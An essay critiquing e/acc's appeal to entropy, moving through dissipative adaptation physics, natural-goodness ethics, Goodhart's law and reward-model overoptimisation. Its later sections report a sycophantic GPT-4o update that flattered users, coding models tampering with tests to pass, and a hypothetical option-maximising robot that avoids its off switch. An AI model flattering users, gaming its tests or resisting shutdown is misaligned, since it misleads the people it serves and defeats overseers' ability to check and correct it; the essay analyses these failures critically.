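England's idea concerns matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force, such as light or shaking, does work on it. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, ask which of two outcomes, A or B, is more likely after a given time. They arrive at

ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = Δ ln *Ω* + Δ ln *P*ᵣ + Δ*Ψ* − Δ*Φ*

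where each Δ is the figure for A minus the figure for B. *Ω* is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. *P*ᵣ is the probability of the reverse journey, which is high when the barriers on the way are low. *Ψ* is the average heat that the system gives off on its way to the outcome, divided by the temperature. *Φ* measures how much that heat varies from one journey to another, and if the heat follows a bell curve, *Φ* is half its variance.

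E/acc relies on the third term. When the other terms are equal, the outcome that gives off more heat on the way is exponentially more likely. They seldom are, and the fourth term alone can reverse the result. Suppose the journey to A gives off 30 units of heat on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the journey to B gives off 40 with a standard deviation of 6. Then *Ψ* − *Φ* is 30 − 2 = 28 for A and 40 − 18 = 22 for B. If the first two terms are equal, A is about 400 times as likely as B, although it gives off less heat. Perunov and colleagues say explicitly that they do not predict that average heat alone will be maximised.

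They explain the mechanism with a particle that hops between three hollows in a row. The particle starts in the middle, between two equally high barriers. An outside force then makes the left-hand barrier and hollow rise and fall together, by half the barrier's height. Most hops to the left happen when that barrier is low. The left-hand hollow is low then too, so the particle gives off as heat the energy it would need to go back. If the barrier is ten times the typical thermal energy, hops to the left are about 27 times as frequent as hops to the right.

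The particle is not directed at releasing heat, because the release of heat plays no part in making it hop. Under this rule, the rate of hopping depends only on the height of the barrier above the particle. If the left-hand hollow rose whenever the barrier fell, the particle would hop left just as often and absorb heat when it did, but it would fall back almost at once. The release of heat therefore explains why the particle stays in the hollow after a hop.

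Over many such hops, matter may drift into shapes that suit the force acting on it. Perunov and colleagues report a simulated chemical mixture that came to resonate at the frequency driving it, and they cite experiments in which tiny silver rods, assembling under coloured light, became tuned to its colour. The results are striking because nothing in the mixture or the silver reproduces. But a system that has absorbed energy in the past won't necessarily keep absorbing it. For example, a wine glass can absorb energy from a singer's note until it breaks, after which the pieces no longer respond to that note.

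Later physicists have been cautious. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea "still somewhat controversial". The formula implies that a route that absorbs work is more likely than its reverse, but not that it is more likely than a different route from the same starting point. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still treats the idea as a hypothesis. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) argues that how well a living process works can't depend on the amount of dissipation alone, and that it sometimes works worse when dissipation is higher.

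*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but argues that it is little help in predicting the future of the universe. The formula requires an outside force that keeps supplying energy. Sunlight does this for the Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing does it for the universe as a whole. Even for planets, the formula is hard to use. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total and turns it into heat without life. Finding out whether life will arise on a planet still requires studying its chemistry.

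### Black holes and sugar

Entropy is "a terrible proxy metric" for judging futures, according to the same critique. A kilogram of sugar that a person eats and turns into body heat produces entropy of about 4 × 10²⁷ *k*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The same kilogram falling into a black hole ten times as massive as the sun adds about 10⁴⁸ *k*, more than 10²⁰ times as much. Someone who wanted to maximise entropy would therefore put the sugar, the person and eventually the planet into the nearest black hole.

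Verdon can reply that e/acc is about capturing free energy and using it to sustain and expand civilisation. In the *Manifold* interview he measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A planet inside a black hole would rank low on that scale, so the reply answers the black hole objection. But it gives up the appeal to entropy, and nothing in physics singles out civilisation as the thing to sustain. According to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a commentary on his debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values. If so, his other values must help decide how much growth is enough.

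### Fifty children and an exploding star

During an argument on LessWrong, Ghatanathoah asked Tyler to consider a sadistic alien who will make a star explode, greatly raising the entropy of the universe, if Tyler agrees to torture fifty children to death. The star is so far away that the explosion would harm nobody. Ghatanathoah asked whether Tyler would do it.

Tyler answered with his point about the long run, that an explosion could destroy living systems. Another commenter pointed out that this implied he would accept the trade if no living things were near the star. Tyler then said that he was only describing how ecosystems behave.

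If the claim is purely descriptive, this is a complete answer. A geologist who says that rivers wear down mountains doesn't have to say whether she would help them do it. But some of Tyler's other remarks are harder to read as description. He called human values "implementation details" and "not the real target", and he said that a civilisation without a practical equivalent of boredom would be "screwed-up". "Real target" can be a descriptive term for the quantity that best predicts what a system will do, or a normative term for the quantity that should take priority when two conflict.

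Tyler's description also fails the test of changed circumstances. In his essay on God's utility function, he gives the example of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, which he says will let us turn order into entropy faster. But its engineers would welcome a design that produced the same electricity with half the waste heat, and therefore less entropy, because their goal is to produce electricity.

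### Does pain matter only as a warning?

Verdon has a better argument than an appeal to the will of the universe. In the *Manifold* interview he says that pleasure and pain evolved as rough signals of how likely we are to persist. Burns hurt, for example, because they can kill. The signals are biased and noisy, and people can trigger them artificially with drugs or slot machines, so he proposes to aim at persistence itself. On this view he is correcting our values by looking at what they were for, rather than deriving a value from a fact.

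A dental patient wants an anaesthetic even when she knows that the extraction is safe and will probably lengthen her life. If pain mattered only as an estimate of danger, she would have no use for an anaesthetic, because she already has a better estimate. We may have evolved to feel pain because it kept our ancestors alive, just as we evolved to like sweetness because sugar fed them, but neither fact makes survival what we really want when we want less pain or more sugar.

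The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave a more careful defence of natural ends in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak needs deep roots, so one with shallow roots is defective. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too. Foot argued that moral judgements about people have the same form. Humans need to be able to rely on one another's promises, for example, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks them lightly.

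This is the best case for letting nature guide our values, because it starts from what is good for a living thing and not from whatever tends to happen. It doesn't support e/acc, because a tornado has no needs and an oak doesn't need the entropy of the universe to increase. It also has trouble with unpleasant natural behaviour. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs, and this is normal for a healthy lion. Foot could answer that human good is different because people act for reasons. She held that someone who chooses not to have children isn't defective, though reproduction is part of a plant's or an animal's natural life. But then what is good for people depends mostly on those reasons, and we have to judge them on their merits, whether or not nature tends in the same direction.

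### When a measure becomes a target

Someone could accept all of this and still want an AI to maximise energy use. She might say that energy has no value in itself, but energy use has risen together with incomes and life expectancy over the last two centuries. She would then be treating energy use as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what she really wants, and she would commit no moral fallacy in doing so.

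The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens.

Suppose a council notices that library loans have risen in the same years as children's reading, and decides to maximise loans. It first copies the branch with the most loans, but that branch was partly lucky last year, so the gain is smaller than its figures suggested (Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional*). Next, the council encourages families to borrow as many books as they can carry. A child who borrows four books a month probably reads more than one who borrows one, but a child who borrows two hundred doesn't read fifty times as much as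 the child who borrows four, because the pattern breaks down far outside its usual range (*extremal*). Then the council cuts the loan period to two days and counts every renewal as a loan. Loans rise but reading doesn't, because keen readers had been causing the loans, rather than loans causing the reading (*causal*). Finally, the council pays librarians a bonus for each loan, and they borrow boxes of books themselves to earn it (*adversarial*).

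In the mildest of these problems, the proxy overstates the value of the option you pick, but picking by it still helps. Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If you pick the option with the highest score out of 1,000, its score will be about 4.6 on average. Because value and error have the same spread, each contributes half of this on average, so the true value is about 2.3. Ranking the options by true value would have given you about 3.2. The 2.3 is well short of the score of 4.6, but it is much better than the average of 0 you would get by choosing at random, and searching more options would raise it further.

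The result changes completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The last column of the table uses a standard example, the Cauchy distribution. Half of its errors are within 1 point of zero, much like ordinary noise, but about one option in 300 is overrated by more than 100 points.

| Options searched | Proxy score of the winner, bell-curve errors | True value of the winner, bell-curve errors | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
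|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the gain is greatest when you search only about six options. In a search of 1,000, about three will have errors above 100, and one of these is nearly always chosen. Its true value is close to that of an option picked at random. A trial of 50 options would probably not reveal the problem, since it has an 85 per cent chance of containing no error that large.

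So if a quantity has gone along with good outcomes, we can infer little from that about what will happen when a powerful system pushes it as high as it can. Both kinds of error could fit the same historical record. In this calculation, the search can at worst achieve nothing, but the council's libraries could end up worse than they started, because no child can borrow books that are boxed up in a librarian's garage.

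### Reward models

AI companies meet this problem whenever they train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which is much cheaper than asking people about every answer. When OpenAI researchers used this method to produce summaries in 2020, people at first liked the summaries more and more. With further training, the predicted score kept rising, but people liked the summaries less.

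Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised answers against the proxies and checked what the gold model thought. One method was simply to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy liked best. They measured how far this moves from the model's ordinary answers by

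*d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

and found that the gold score closely followed

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The first term is the benefit of optimising, and the second is the damage, which grows faster.

With illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the best of 10 answers gets a gold score of 0.9. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, falls to 1.0 with a million and returns to zero at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

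The usual precaution is to penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because a model can then get an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its original behaviour and being no more useful than before. The errors in the open reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, so this failure isn't inevitable, but they warned that future sources of reward might be different.

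In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Approval had been a reasonable sign of a helpful answer until OpenAI trained the model to earn it. The update had also done well in small trials with users, which relied on much the same sign.

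One remedy is to keep correcting the proxy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly gathered new preferences about a model's latest answers and retrained the reward model on them. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds, but later rounds also brought smaller improvements. Starting each round from the original model was the safest approach. With other approaches, a model that had gone wrong early often failed to recover.

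Better models haven't made the problem go away. The coding models that METR caught tampering with their tests in 2025 and 2026 were more capable than any that Gao and colleagues studied, and their ability helped them find ways to pass without doing the work. Goodhart's law applies whether or not these models want the score, as long as the search is strong enough and the measure has errors in it.

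### Machines that keep their options open

In one well-known case, entropy really was the objective. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, simulated objects that moved so as to keep as many futures open as possible. At each moment, the program pushed an object with a force

*F* = *T* × (slope of *S* at the object's present position)

where *S* is the entropy of all the paths the object might follow over a set period, and *T* sets how hard the program pushes.

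An object in a corridor of five squares moves to a neighbouring square every second. Over two seconds, it can take two paths from either end square, three from the squares next to those and four from the middle. If each path is equally likely, the entropy at each square is the logarithm of its number of paths, so the force pushes the object towards the middle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer got more surprising behaviour from the same rule. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and balanced it there, because the pole can move in more ways from the top. A disc that couldn't enter a tube used a smaller disc to knock a third one out of it. Nobody had given these objects a task. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that intelligence and maximising entropy might be deeply connected.

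These objects pass tests that the gas and the silver flakes failed. If a door at one end of the corridor opens into a large hall, the object will leave the middle and go through it, provided the program looks far enough ahead. So the simulated system is directed at a kind of entropy, as its programmers intended. But this entropy measures the variety of futures the object could have, which has little to do with how much heat the object gives off now. A forest could turn sunlight into heat at a high rate without anything in it comparing possible futures. The experiment therefore doesn't support Tyler's claim about ecosystems, or Schneider and Sagan's about life.

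Critics have attacked the mathematics as well as the larger claims. The physicist Bert Kappen argued in a 2013 comment that if time advances in steps and the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy and the force is zero. The corridor avoids this because its walls leave fewer choices at the ends. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that animals don't behave like this. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes rather than holding back to keep its options open.

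Their objection also explains why the rule would make a poor goal. Options are useful because at some point you take one. The woman saving for a flat has more possible futures with £12,000 in the bank than she will have after paying the deposit, so under this rule she would never buy. The rule would be worse in a machine that people need to be able to turn off. The robot that faced two doors did best by avoiding the off switch under most, but not all, of its possible reward functions. A robot whose objective is to keep its options open would avoid the switch every time, and it would value the kitchen and the garden only as places it could still go.
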